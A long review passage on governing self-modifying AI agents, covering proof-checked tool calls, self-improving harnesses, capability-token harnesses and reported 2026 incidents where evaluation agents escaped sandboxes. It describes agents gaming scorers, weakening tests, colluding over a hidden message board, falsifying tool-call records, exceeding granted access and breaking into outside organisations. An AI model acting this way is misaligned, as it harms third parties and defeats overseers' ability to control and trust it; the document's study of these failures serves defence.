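*Governable Individuals* applies the same design to robots. It is a perspective article that contains no theorem and relies on the proofs and experiments in *Governed Individuation*. The rule set for robots also covers the format of a robot's memory, the bodies it may occupy, who may update it and how auditors can inspect its history. Moving a robot's software to a new body or changing the supplier of its model therefore requires the operator's signature.

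The system automatically allows and logs learning that stays within the rules. For example, a robot might learn that a glass shelf bends and that it should grip objects on it lower down. This makes it better at its job without giving it new authority. If it generalised from this to ignoring its grip limits whenever it was uncertain, it would be going outside the rules. The system must also log deletions, because removing a harmful memory without a record would destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

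The article acknowledges that the design still depends on the operator's judgment. The operator may freeze a bad rule set, one that either blocks useful work or permits so much that the agent never needs a signature. Operators who receive too many signing requests may also approve them out of habit, as many users do with permission prompts. The researchers suggest a lighter signature for routine changes within limits the operator has already approved. That would reduce the operator's work, but those limits would in effect become the real ceiling on the agent's permissions.

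The researchers have built a robot runtime called AEROS that carries out the signed and logged changes. The strongest effect monitor is part of separate test software, so the evidence that it catches disguised actions comes from file operations. It is unclear how well a monitor could recognise the effects of physical actions, and the researchers know of no demonstration that follows one robot through the whole process.

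### A proof with every action

Working out an action's effects is the hardest part of an effect gate. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) gives most of this work to the agent. The people involved first agree on a contract, which contains conditions that must always hold and a model of each tool that lists every state using the tool might lead to. With each tool call, the agent must supply a proof that the conditions will still hold in whichever of those states results.

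A trusted program called the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof in Lean and runs the call only if the proof is correct. Checking a proof is mechanical even though finding one can be difficult, so a simple trusted program can check the work of a much more capable untrusted one.

In one example, an agent arranges a trip with a budget of €2,000. The Airlock records the maximum cost of each payment in a ledger before asking the payment provider to make it. If the ledger totals b, the agent must prove that b + q ≤ 2,000 before it can pay up to q. After booking a hotel for €900, it could prove this for a payment of €1,000 but not for one of €1,200. If the Airlock waited for receipts before updating the ledger, the agent could commit the same money twice.

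Some information may be hidden from the agent, so its proof must work for every state consistent with what it can see. The state may also change while the agent is looking for a proof. During that time, the Airlock runs control steps, which keep the contract's conditions true and end the contract if necessary. The agent states how many of these steps may pass before its call, and the proof must cover any changes they allow.

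With an ordinary policy engine, someone has to write rules that permit only safe calls. With the Airlock, they write conditions that must remain true, and the agent can take any action that it proves will keep them true. The conditions can even be impossible for any program to decide in every case, because the Airlock only checks a proof about one call.

### From the contract to the world

Ciliberto and colleagues prove three main safety results, each adding assumptions. Theorem 1 states that the contract's conditions hold from its start until it closes. It assumes that the proof checker accepts only true statements, that the tool models include everything the tools can do, that the control steps start the contract correctly and preserve its conditions, and that the Airlock runs as specified.

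That guarantee concerns the Airlock's records. Theorem 3 extends it to the world by assuming that the records stay accurate and that the conditions give people the protection they want. For the first assumption to hold in the budget example, the payment provider must never charge more than the maximum in the ledger. The second assumption can fail even if every proof is correct. A contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match could result in a useless trip.

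Theorem 5 extends the guarantee to every agent, including a malicious one. It assumes isolation, meaning that the agent affects the world, the records and any running tool only through calls that the Airlock runs. The tool models then need to describe the tools and outside services, but not interference by the agent.

Suppose instead that the agent has its own access to the payment account and spends money while one of the Airlock's tools is running. If the ledger does not change, it becomes inaccurate. If the ledger records the overspending, the contract's condition is false, and the tool's model should have included that possibility. But if the model allows the agent to overspend during any call, no call can be proved safe, and the agent would be unable to do its job.

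Isolation is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary. An agent may keep direct access to a service if the models cover everything it could do there and the conditions would still hold. Isolating the agent's tools also doesn't stop it from sending what it sees to an outside model provider, even if every tool call has a valid proof.

This approach depends heavily on the sandbox, as the coding agent example shows. A tool that runs the test would need a model of everything the new code might do. If the sandbox lets the command write anywhere in the workspace, the model must allow for any change there, and the agent could not prove that a permissions file stored there would stay the same. The proof is easy if the sandbox makes that file read-only, because the operating system then enforces a limit that would be very hard to establish by analysing the code.

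Ciliberto and colleagues have formalised their definitions and proofs in Lean, which makes mistakes in the mathematics unlikely. They have not evaluated how often agents can find the necessary proofs in time, or whether people can write contracts that match their intentions. An agent that finds no proofs is safe but does nothing, so an evaluation would also have to count completed tasks.

### Isolation as an assumption

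| Work | What it proves | What it assumes about isolation |
|---|---|---|
| *Governed Individuation* | An upper limit on the probability of a forbidden effect, whatever the agent learns | Learned parts cannot write to the rules, signatures or gate, and every action passes the gate |
| *Governable Individuals* | Nothing beyond the results of *Governed Individuation* | It states no separate assumption, but its design requires the gate to intercept every action |
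| Ciliberto and colleagues | The contract's conditions hold at every moment, for any agent | The agent affects the world, the records and running tools only through calls that the Airlock runs |

None of these proofs shows that a particular agent is isolated. Theorem 1 of *Governed Individuation* counts a failure of isolation under δ_impl, the term that covers ways around the gate. The experiments did not measure δ_impl, and their 32 disguised actions tested only the gate's estimates. An operator adding up the theorem's three terms would therefore have a rough figure for errors in those estimates, a negligible figure for δ_hash and no figure for δ_impl.

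Forbidden actions got through in both Microsoft's agent and Gemini CLI by routes that the check didn't cover. A theorem about the check would not have applied to them, which suggests that this term is not negligible.

NemoClaw's default settings in version 0.0.34 break the write-set discipline more directly, because the agent can write to both the settings file and its digest. An operator who kept rules in the same folder would have to lock it before the agent started, because a digest computed after the agent edited the rules would match the edited version.

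## Agents that rewrite their own software

Developers want agents to improve their own harnesses because a better harness lets the same model solve more tasks. But an agent that can rewrite its whole harness can also remove the checks that restrain it.

### Propose, test, keep or discard

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, describe the loop that most of these systems follow, in which the model's weights stay frozen. The system runs the current harness on development tasks and looks for recurring failures. It then proposes an edit to the harness's code, tests the edited version on other tasks, and keeps or discards the edit.

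Suppose the coding agent often runs out of context because it reads whole files. The loop might propose a tool that shows 100 lines at a time. If the agent then solves more of the test tasks, the tool becomes part of the harness for all later work.

The theoretical Gödel machine would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change helps. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, used benchmark results instead of proofs. It rewrote the code of a coding agent, tested each version in a sandbox, and kept an archive of versions that later rounds could start from. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reports that the system's creators also found that it gamed its own tests.

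Some systems adopt rewrites without testing whether they improve performance. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) let each model rewrite a 49-line harness almost without restriction. Before adopting a new version, the system checked only that it ran and stayed within a limit on added lines. After five rounds, the harnesses written by GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 scored about 5 percentage points above the original on held-out tasks, but GPT-5.6 Luna's scored below it. With a performance test, the system might have rejected the edits that lowered Luna's score.

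### What the loop must not reach

A performance test helps only if the agent can't change it. Suppose a harness really solves a share p of the tasks, and the evaluator wrongly passes a share q of the failures. The measured score is

p + q(1 − p).

A sound evaluator passes no failures, so q is 0. If the agent solves 40% of tasks (p = 0.40), a real improvement to 0.45 raises the score by 0.05. An edit that makes the evaluator pass half of all failures raises the score to 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.70 without solving another task. The loop would select this edit over the real improvement even if it also cut p to 0.30, because the score would still be 0.65.

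An agent can end up weakening its tests without intending to cheat. If one edit in a hundred happens to weaken a test, a loop that keeps the highest-scoring version will tend to keep that edit. Shah and Kathrotia cite audits in which self-improving agents weakened tests and edited scoring programs they could write to, and others in which agents changed or deleted their own logs.

Under Ganesan's rule, the agent may edit whatever it could legitimately want to change, but nothing that would let it change its own grade. Other parts need protection because they record the agent's actions or limit what it can do.

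| Part | May the agent change it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tools and context handling | Yes, if the edit passes the test | They affect how well the agent works |
| The agent's own checks before it finishes a task | Yes, if the edit passes the test | They help it find mistakes but don't determine its score |
| Evaluator | No | The agent could have failures counted as successes |
| Hidden tests | No, and it must not read them | It could write code that passes only those tests |
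| Audit log | No; a separate program adds entries | It could remove evidence of what it did |
| Permissions | No | It could give itself more authority |
| Budget | No | It could raise its score just by spending more |

Hidden tests also become less reliable the more often they are used to choose edits, even if the agent never sees them. If a useless edit has a 5% chance of passing by luck and the loop tries 20 such edits, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend measuring the final result on a third set of tasks that the loop has never used to choose an edit.

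If an operator tightens the safety rules, archived versions of the agent keep the scores they earned under the looser rules. The loop may then return to an unsafe version unless someone retests the archived versions.

An attacker can also compromise the agent through its development tasks. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which a few poisoned tasks led a self-modifying agent to write permanent rules that disabled security checks in later work. A protected evaluator would not prevent this if it tested only whether the agent had solved each task.

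### Gated and unconstrained rewriting compared

Shah and Kathrotia also compared free rewriting with a gated loop on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bugs in Python projects. Twelve tasks were for development, eight were for validation, and 40 were held out. Half of the held-out tasks came from a project that neither method had worked on.

The unconstrained and gated methods both started from the same 142-line harness. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the agent, and another model proposed the edits. The unconstrained method rewrote all four of the harness's files at once, with no validation and no token limit. The gated method changed one file at a time and kept an edit only if it passed on the validation tasks and used at most 110,000 tokens per task. A third method left the code alone and added written rules to the agent's instructions. Shah and Kathrotia then ran the finished harnesses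 with a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon.

| Harness | Solved with Flash | Tokens per task | Solved with Argon | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 of 40 (5%) | 114,800 | 4 of 40 (10%) | 140,400 |
| Written rules added | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 60,500 | 6 of 40 (15%) | 143,900 |
| Unconstrained rewrite | 17 of 40 (42.5%) | 451,600 | 12 of 40 (30%) | 284,700 |
| Gated rewrite | 16 of 40 (40%) | 46,700 | 15 of 40 (37.5%) | 64,800 |

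The success rates don't support the abstract's claim that gated rewriting outperformed full rewrites across models. The gated harness solved one task fewer than the unconstrained one with Flash and three more with Argon, and with 40 tasks either difference could be chance. The difference in token use is much clearer, as the gated harness used about a tenth as many tokens with Flash and less than a quarter as many with Argon.

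One rejected edit helps explain the savings. The gated loop proposed raising the agent's turn limit from 12 to 18. This helped on the development tasks, but the gate rejected it because validation accuracy fell and token use exceeded the cap. The unconstrained rewrite raised the turn limit to 28.

The experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from the gate, because the gated method also edited one file at a time and had 100 trial runs, compared with 24 for the unconstrained method. Shah and Kathrotia also report only one search for each method. Both methods used an external evaluator that the agent couldn't edit, so the experiment didn't test for tampering.

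The first written rule was an instruction not to finish with an empty or untested change. With Flash, the share of runs on the second project that ended that way still rose from 15% to 30%. It fell to zero with the gated harness, which enforced a similar rule in code.

### The Infinity Machine's protected kernel

Ganesan built the Infinity Machine to search for solutions to open problems in science and mathematics. Its editable part, called the genome, contains prompts, tools, skills and notes on past work. A protected kernel contains the scoring programs, the hidden data, the version history, the budget and the gate that accepts edits. Agents work in sandboxes that contain none of the kernel's code.

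The kernel rejects an edit without testing it if the edit changes any byte of a kernel file or affects more than 12 files. Otherwise, it tests the new version on two sets of tasks, one of them held out. The new version's score on each set may fall by at most 0.03, and its cost may be at most 1.5 times that of the current version.

If the score rises by more than 0.3, the kernel holds the edit until a person has reviewed it. This is sensible because a jump that large may mean the agent has found a flaw in the evaluator, but the rule catches only large flaws. In the earlier example, an evaluator that passed 60% of failures would raise the score from 0.40 to 0.76 and trigger a review, while one that passed 40% would raise it to 0.64 and would not.

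The other limits allow gradual decline because they compare each version only with the one before it. Five accepted edits could together lower the score by 0.15 and multiply the cost by 7.6.

Ganesan reports only one edit that went through the full gate. The edit added four pieces of advice that the system had drawn from its own records. The score on the first set of tasks rose from 0.927 to 0.944 and the held-out score stayed at 1.000, but the cost doubled, so the kernel rejected the edit. Every discovery in the paper therefore came from the original genome, and Ganesan concludes that there is no evidence yet that the system improves itself on these problems. There is also little evidence of how well the gate would stop a harmful edit.

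Agents exploited lenient scoring in the protected evaluators four times, usually within one round, without changing any kernel file. One task was to build the smallest possible neural network that could add ten-digit numbers. An agent claimed to have built one with a single parameter, but it had written four others into the program as constants, which the scorer did not count. Ganesan, the system's operator, also wrote two verifiers that agents could exploit for a full iteration before Ganesan fixed them.

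In 104 recorded runs, agents beat their starting solution's score 39 times, but eight of those gains came at least partly from flaws in a scorer that Ganesan later corrected.

A protected evaluator can also contain an unintentional error. In one run, an agent wrote an evaluator to score sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that sort any input. The goal was to find smaller networks, but the agent reversed the scale, so larger networks scored higher. A network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record of 180 scored 0.455, and a record-breaking 179 would have scored 0.364. Automated tests, an audit by a second agent and an independent check of the result all missed the error.

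Reading the agents' reports would have caught some of the gaming sooner. In two of the four cases, the agents had described the exploit before Ganesan noticed it in the scores. Ganesan saw no attempt to read hidden data or escape a sandbox, but did not search the logs systematically for one.

### Ouroboros's review of its own core

The agent in the Infinity Machine cannot change its gate. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose agent can change nearly all of its own code, including its core, while people are using it. The system's longest public deployment, an agent called Hope, had been running for 161 days by 6 August 2026. It had talked with about 3,600 people and recorded 1,085 changes to its own code. Users can suggest changes, but the agent decides which ones to pursue.

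To review a change, the system runs a set of fixed checks, computes a digest of the change and sends the change to a panel of language models. It computes the digest again before accepting the change, so the agent can't get approval for one version and install another. The change can't pass if too few models respond.

The panel recently blocked 63.5% of attempted changes, but Razzhigaev and colleagues do not report how many harmful changes it let through.

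Some controls are outside the agent. A supervisor program handles the emergency stop command before the agent receives it, and the agent can't raise the spending limit with its ordinary tools. But the review code is in the same repository as the code the agent rewrites. The owner can choose a mode that blocks all changes to the repository, one that blocks changes to the governing files, or one that allows changes to those files if the reviewers approve. In the last mode, the agent could propose a change to the review process for its later proposals.

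The agent can also switch to a different model, which replaces its decision policy, π, even if the rest of the harness stays the same. The new model may cost more or refuse fewer requests. Razzhigaev and colleagues therefore treat the choice of model as a configuration change that needs auditing.

The researchers acknowledge that the reviewing models may share the agent's blind spots, and that one setting skips the review of how a change affects the whole repository. They also acknowledge that they followed a single deployment instead of comparing several agents under controlled conditions. No recorded episode involved resistance to shutdown, but one deployment is weak evidence about others.

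Ouroboros also scored well on benchmarks, including 86.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. Razzhigaev and colleagues ran these tests on frozen versions with self-modification turned off, so the scores do not measure the effect of Hope's changes to itself.

### L3M's tokens and types

Tests and reviewers can both approve a bad edit. L3M, a harness that Amazon researchers released in September 2026, is designed to limit what an agent's new software can do even when nobody has noticed a problem with it. The aim is to let agents become more capable without gaining more authority (Eisenach, George et al., 2026).

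Each agent has a grant, a list of what it may do. When the agent starts, the harness creates a capability token for each permission in the grant, such as access to certain folders or websites. Every operation that uses files, the network or other programs requires the matching token, and only the part of the harness that defines a type of token can create tokens of that type. If an agent has no network token, the harness doesn't offer network tools to the model.

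Agents can add tools by writing programs in Lean. In most programming languages, a function's type describes what it accepts and returns. In L3M, a tool's type also lists the kinds of access the tool may use, so the type serves as a permission request.

Suppose the coding agent keeps searching every source file for the same fault. It can write a search tool whose type requires only permission to read files. If the code also fetches a web page, it doesn't match its type, and Lean rejects it. If the type requires network access but the agent has no network token, the harness doesn't offer the tool. L3M restricts what the program can express, so it doesn't have to work out what each action would do, as an effect-based gate does.

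L3M checks the form of the source code before Lean fully processes it, because processing a Lean file can itself run code. Rejecting the program afterwards would not undo what that code had done.

### Narrower grants and separate duties

Omohundro expected that a system unable to edit its own code might build a separate agent to get around the restriction. L3M lets agents start other agents, but a child's grant must fit within its parent's. The harness refuses any request that exceeds this limit instead of trimming it to fit.

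A parent also shares its budget with its children. If it has 100 model calls and lends 30 to one child and 40 to another, it keeps 30. For one batch of loans, L3M proves that

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ + r ≤ b,

where b is the parent's limit, each c is a loan to one child, and r is what the parent has left.

L3M's other main principle is separation of duties. Nobody who can write an action may also authorise it, and no process that can read private data may also send data out. For example, an agent may edit a Makefile, a file of commands for building software, but only a person can approve it. The approval includes a digest of the file, so any later edit cancels the approval.

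Operators have to set up some of these divisions themselves. In one, the first agent reads private code and has no network access, while the second searches the web and gets private information only from the first agent's messages. If those messages have a fixed total length of k bytes, the second agent can leak at most 8k bits of private information, however much it sends.

This limit can still be too high. A 100-byte message can carry 800 bits, more than enough for a 256-bit secret key. The bound also assumes that the agents have no other channel, such as shared files or the timing of their messages. L3M does not yet enforce a limit on the information that passes between agents.

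### What L3M's theorems prove

The guarantees come from theorems about individual checks in the code that L3M runs. Eisenach and colleagues state what each one depends on.

| Subject | What the theorem proves | What it assumes or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| File access | No path, as written, leads out of the agent's folders | The harness must catch misleading links when it opens a file |
| Authority | A child's grant fits within its parent's when the child starts, and no agent can grant itself authority | A person may later give an agent more |
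| Tokens | The harness creates tokens only for permissions in the grant | The build process must prevent forged tokens |
| Budget | One batch of loans stays within the parent's limit | It doesn't cover later loans and repayments |
| New tools | Every component that a tool names directly is an approved one | Lean's processing and the code that performs each operation must be correct |
| Review | By default, the harness reviews every tool whose effects it can neither undo nor limit in advance | The reviewer may make a mistake |
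| Undo | Restoring a file returns the bytes it had before | Git must return what it stored, and data that has left the machine can't come back |

Eisenach and colleagues argue that the checks together confine a malicious tool, and they support this with tests, but they have not proved it, and no theorem covers a whole session. The trusted computing base includes Lean, Linux and the model provider's service. An operator can also give an agent a shell (a program that runs commands) with no sandbox, and the confinement argument does not cover that agent.

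L3M is itself a Lean program that an agent could try to improve. If an edit breaks one of the theorems, the harness won't build. But the agent could weaken the theorem or add an assumption so that the proof succeeds again, which amounts to editing the evaluator. Eisenach and colleagues therefore recommend that someone other than that agent hold the specification and the evaluation criteria.

### What L3M's limits cost

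To measure how much work agents can still do under these limits, Eisenach and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 three attempts at each of 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0.0. In the most restricted versions, the agent had no shell, and every tool was either reversible or limited in advance by a token.

| Harness | Tasks solved at least once in three attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with no permission checks | 59.5% |
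| L3M with a shell and no review | 41.7% |
| L3M without a shell | 27.0% |
| L3M without a shell or agent-written tools | 24.3% |

By this measure, L3M scored about two-thirds as high without a shell as with one. The number of successful attempts fell further, from 34 to 18, so removing the shell also made the agent less reliable. The ability to write new tools changed the result by only one task, which is too small a difference to show that it helps.

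The gap between Claude Code and L3M with a shell is a poor measure of how much security reduces performance, because only Claude Code's shell could reach the network. Eisenach and colleagues also had not tuned L3M's prompts or context handling, and they expect its results to improve.

In further tests, a second model reviewed every shell command. The two versions tested had success rates of 40.5% and 43.2%, close to the 41.7% without review. Review increased model calls by about 85% and token use by about 50%.

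Only 2.4% of reviewed commands ended in a disagreement that a person would have had to settle. But the tests included no attacks, so they don't measure how often the reviewer would stop a harmful command.

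## How confinement has failed in practice

The tests of L3M included no attacks, but in 2026 AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full ability, both companies ran the evaluations without some of the safeguards used in their public products. They relied on sandboxes to contain the attacks.

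### A permitted service that led outside

OpenAI's agents ran in containers with no direct connection to the internet. Some of their work needed software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, an internal service that supplies copies of packages from public registries. The list of permitted destinations, D, was short, but the agents' reach also depended on F(s), everything Artifactory would do for them.

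Artifactory did not keep its users' activity separate, so agents that OpenAI meant to isolate could leave messages for one another with the access they already had. It could also fetch material from outside, and agents that exploited flaws in it could reach the internet. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the first message to 12 May and the first internet connection made through these flaws to 26 May.

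From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which each agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden string. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of these agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

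The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They also gained administrator control of one group of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). About 95% of the agents ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

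Tasks that the agents couldn't solve were a major cause. In OpenAI's evaluations, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Some of the unsolved tasks are impossible because the weakness they specify can't be exploited.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They did not submit flags produced this way because they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have passed by submitting them.

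METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions. METR's explanation better fits agents that already had the flags. But its three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 transcripts. Since that model had taken part in the attack, METR could not rule out that it had misrepresented some of what it read.

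OpenAI had already repaired Artifactory once. Agents gained administrator access to it in June, and their heavy use caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the functions it knew to be vulnerable and removed a credential that many agents shared. Less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet through it again, using a different flaw. The first repair had narrowed F(s) only where OpenAI knew of a problem. After the intrusion, OpenAI removed Artifactory from D, required a microVM for every workload of this kind and at first denied all outbound traffic.

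### Warnings that did not stop the runs

OpenAI also had monitoring that could have limited the damage. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI's technical report gives the details.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Agents kept using Artifactory in both ways |
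| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Responders to the outage found an unauthorised administrator account | OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day |

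Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and the intrusion had ended by 19 July. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring, which reads the models' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But responders received the June alert and let the run continue, so an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

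The agents also experimented with falsifying the records that investigators rely on. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had made a tool call appear to do something other than what it did. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, though it might have missed subtler ones. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those logs are separate from the transcripts that OpenAI supplied.

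### Boundaries left open by mistake

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models reached the internet and broke into the systems of three organisations.

Anthropic intended these runs to have no internet access, and the models were told in the prompt that they had none. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the evaluation environment, left the connection open, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out of the environment. While looking for a flag in a fictional company's network, they found real systems and treated them as part of the exercise.

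| Model | What it did to real systems | How it responded to signs that they were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data | Recognised in every run that the system was real, but did not stop |
| Claude Mythos 5, in one run | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 systems in about an hour | Considered that the internet might be real, then concluded that it was simulated |
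| An internal research model, in one run | Scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The prompt also removed a reason for caution, since a model that believes it has no internet access will mistake a real company for a simulated one. Anthropic thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly listed the systems in scope. A clearer prompt might have helped, but checking the connection before the evaluation would have dealt with the error directly.

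The earliest incident dates from April, but nobody noticed any of them until July. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, so an auditor who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had a 4% chance of seeing one. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the incidents either. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it first found suspicious transcripts. It plans to monitor transcripts continuously and check its vendors' environments more rigorously.

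OpenAI made a configuration error in September, after it had tightened its sandboxes. A research model used the error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The model was training in an environment that OpenAI had meant to keep offline, and it used the connection to reach another company's chatbot, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports.

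### Outside software that trusted an agent's files

Software at another organisation can open a file that an agent sent it, just as a harness can load a settings file that the agent edited.

Hugging Face's data-processing service accepts datasets from users and opens them automatically. The agents uploaded malicious datasets, and when the service processed them, the agents gained access to Hugging Face's internal systems. Mythos 5's published package reached a security company in a similar way. The company's scanner installs new packages to check them for malware, and installing this one ran the model's code. Anthropic believes the scanner treated packages from the registry as safe to install. The model obtained the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems, although it had not known the company existed when it published the package.

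In a third case, which stayed within OpenAI, an agent replaced the stored copy of a trusted container image, the set of files from which a container starts. Any other evaluation that started a container from that copy would have run the agent's code. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened.

Anyone who receives an agent's files can open them in a sandbox without credentials or network access. Hugging Face and the security company had no reason to expect files from an escaped agent, but both accept files from strangers and would have needed the same protection against a human attacker.

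### What a fixed policy preserves

An evaluation normally runs a saved version of a model, so the decision policy would have stayed the same (πₜ = π₀) throughout an unauthorised intrusion. But the text the agents had seen changed, and came to include requests from other agents.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in response to those requests. METR found that these agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but believed it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. They had already chosen to use a forbidden channel, so the figure doesn't show how the tens of thousands of other agents would have responded.

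The tendency to work around obstacles came at least partly from training. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but its interface could not set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI reviewed a training run behind the research model and found that such probing became more common as training went on. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as frequent, but serious cases, such as sharing data the agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

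The policy that OpenAI froze for the evaluation therefore already had the habits that caused the trouble. Policy invariance keeps a policy from getting worse, but it also preserves any flaws the policy already has. Freezing Opus 4.7 would preserve whatever led it to continue in all four runs. Both companies plan further safety training, which works only by changing π.

Keeping the governing rules fixed would not have been enough either. ExploitGym's instructions limited the agents to the specified weakness, and the agents broke this rule without editing it. They later changed some access rules, and OpenAI eventually deleted 22 administrator accounts they had created. Protecting those rules could have blocked that part of the intrusion. But the agents built the message board without changing any rules, using the access OpenAI had given them for installing packages.

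The same weights can also behave much better in a different setting. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its production harness and system prompt could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. But a hundredth of 700 agents is still seven, and the number of attackers might not fall in proportion to each agent's tendency to attack, because the agents recruited one another.

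### Whether a better sandbox would have held

Arguably, the policies hardly mattered, because a properly built sandbox would have contained even these agents. Anthropic similarly considers its own three incidents closer to a failure of the harness and of operations than to a failure of alignment. Its models used basic techniques and did not deliberately try to escape, so a closed connection would very probably have prevented all three.

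OpenAI's case also gives this view some support. On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, and the agent got out only by going through Artifactory, a service for which OpenAI had made an exception.

The other barriers did less well. Two agents independently took control of the virtual machine around their containers. On 19 July, others used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape from a container in OpenAI's own infrastructure. An update might have prevented this second failure, but no update existed for the flaws in Artifactory because they were new.

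OpenAI's later tests suggest that such flaws are common. After July it kept a few connections for metrics, logging and authentication, and had teams of agents attack them. According to Business Standard, the agents found flaws in almost every one of these services, which gave them limited internet access. OpenAI has since patched the services and tightened its network rules, but removing a service is safer than trying to perfect it, because a sandbox is secure only if every connection is. If each of ten services had a 90% chance of being secure, and their flaws were independent, the chance that all ten were secure would be about 35%.

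The September incident is evidence about people more than about sandboxes. OpenAI knew the risk and had strong reasons to be careful, yet it left a configuration error that a model could use. If every sandbox that fails, including this one, counts as badly built, no incident could disprove the claim that properly built sandboxes hold. That claim also doesn't help an operator, who needs to know beforehand whether a particular sandbox will hold.

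Closing a connection would have blocked the route the agents took in Anthropic's case, and removing one shared service would have done so in OpenAI's. The agents might still have found other routes, since the OpenAI agents searched for days and switched methods when one failed. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the two companies' accounts, because they omit the number of sandboxes that held against agents trying equally hard to get out.

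The case of Anthropic's research model is also a reason to care about a model's policy even when the boundary is mainly at fault. Once the connection was open, the attack ended only because the model decided to stop. By then it had already compromised a company, and Anthropic acknowledges that one run is weak evidence that newer models are safer.

### Pauses, monitoring and safety cases

Anthropic temporarily halted training and evaluations in response to its incidents, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July and locked away its weights.

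In August OpenAI announced a wider pause. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It was also extending its monitoring to all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers.

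Evidence of how well such monitoring works is limited. In an earlier test on a long-running internal model, OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had taken unwanted actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions than had been caught before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. The test used behaviour that OpenAI already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would catch new kinds.

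The September incident led to another pause, in the training of OpenAI's most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had barred internet access during it and fixed the flaws its agents had found. The Straits Times reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the intrusion into Hugging Face was far from the only incident.

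OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that nobody should rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI still depends heavily on sandboxes during training, when it knows least about a model's behaviour. As a model gains more access, the company relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. A model must pass a safety review before each new stage, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet these standards.

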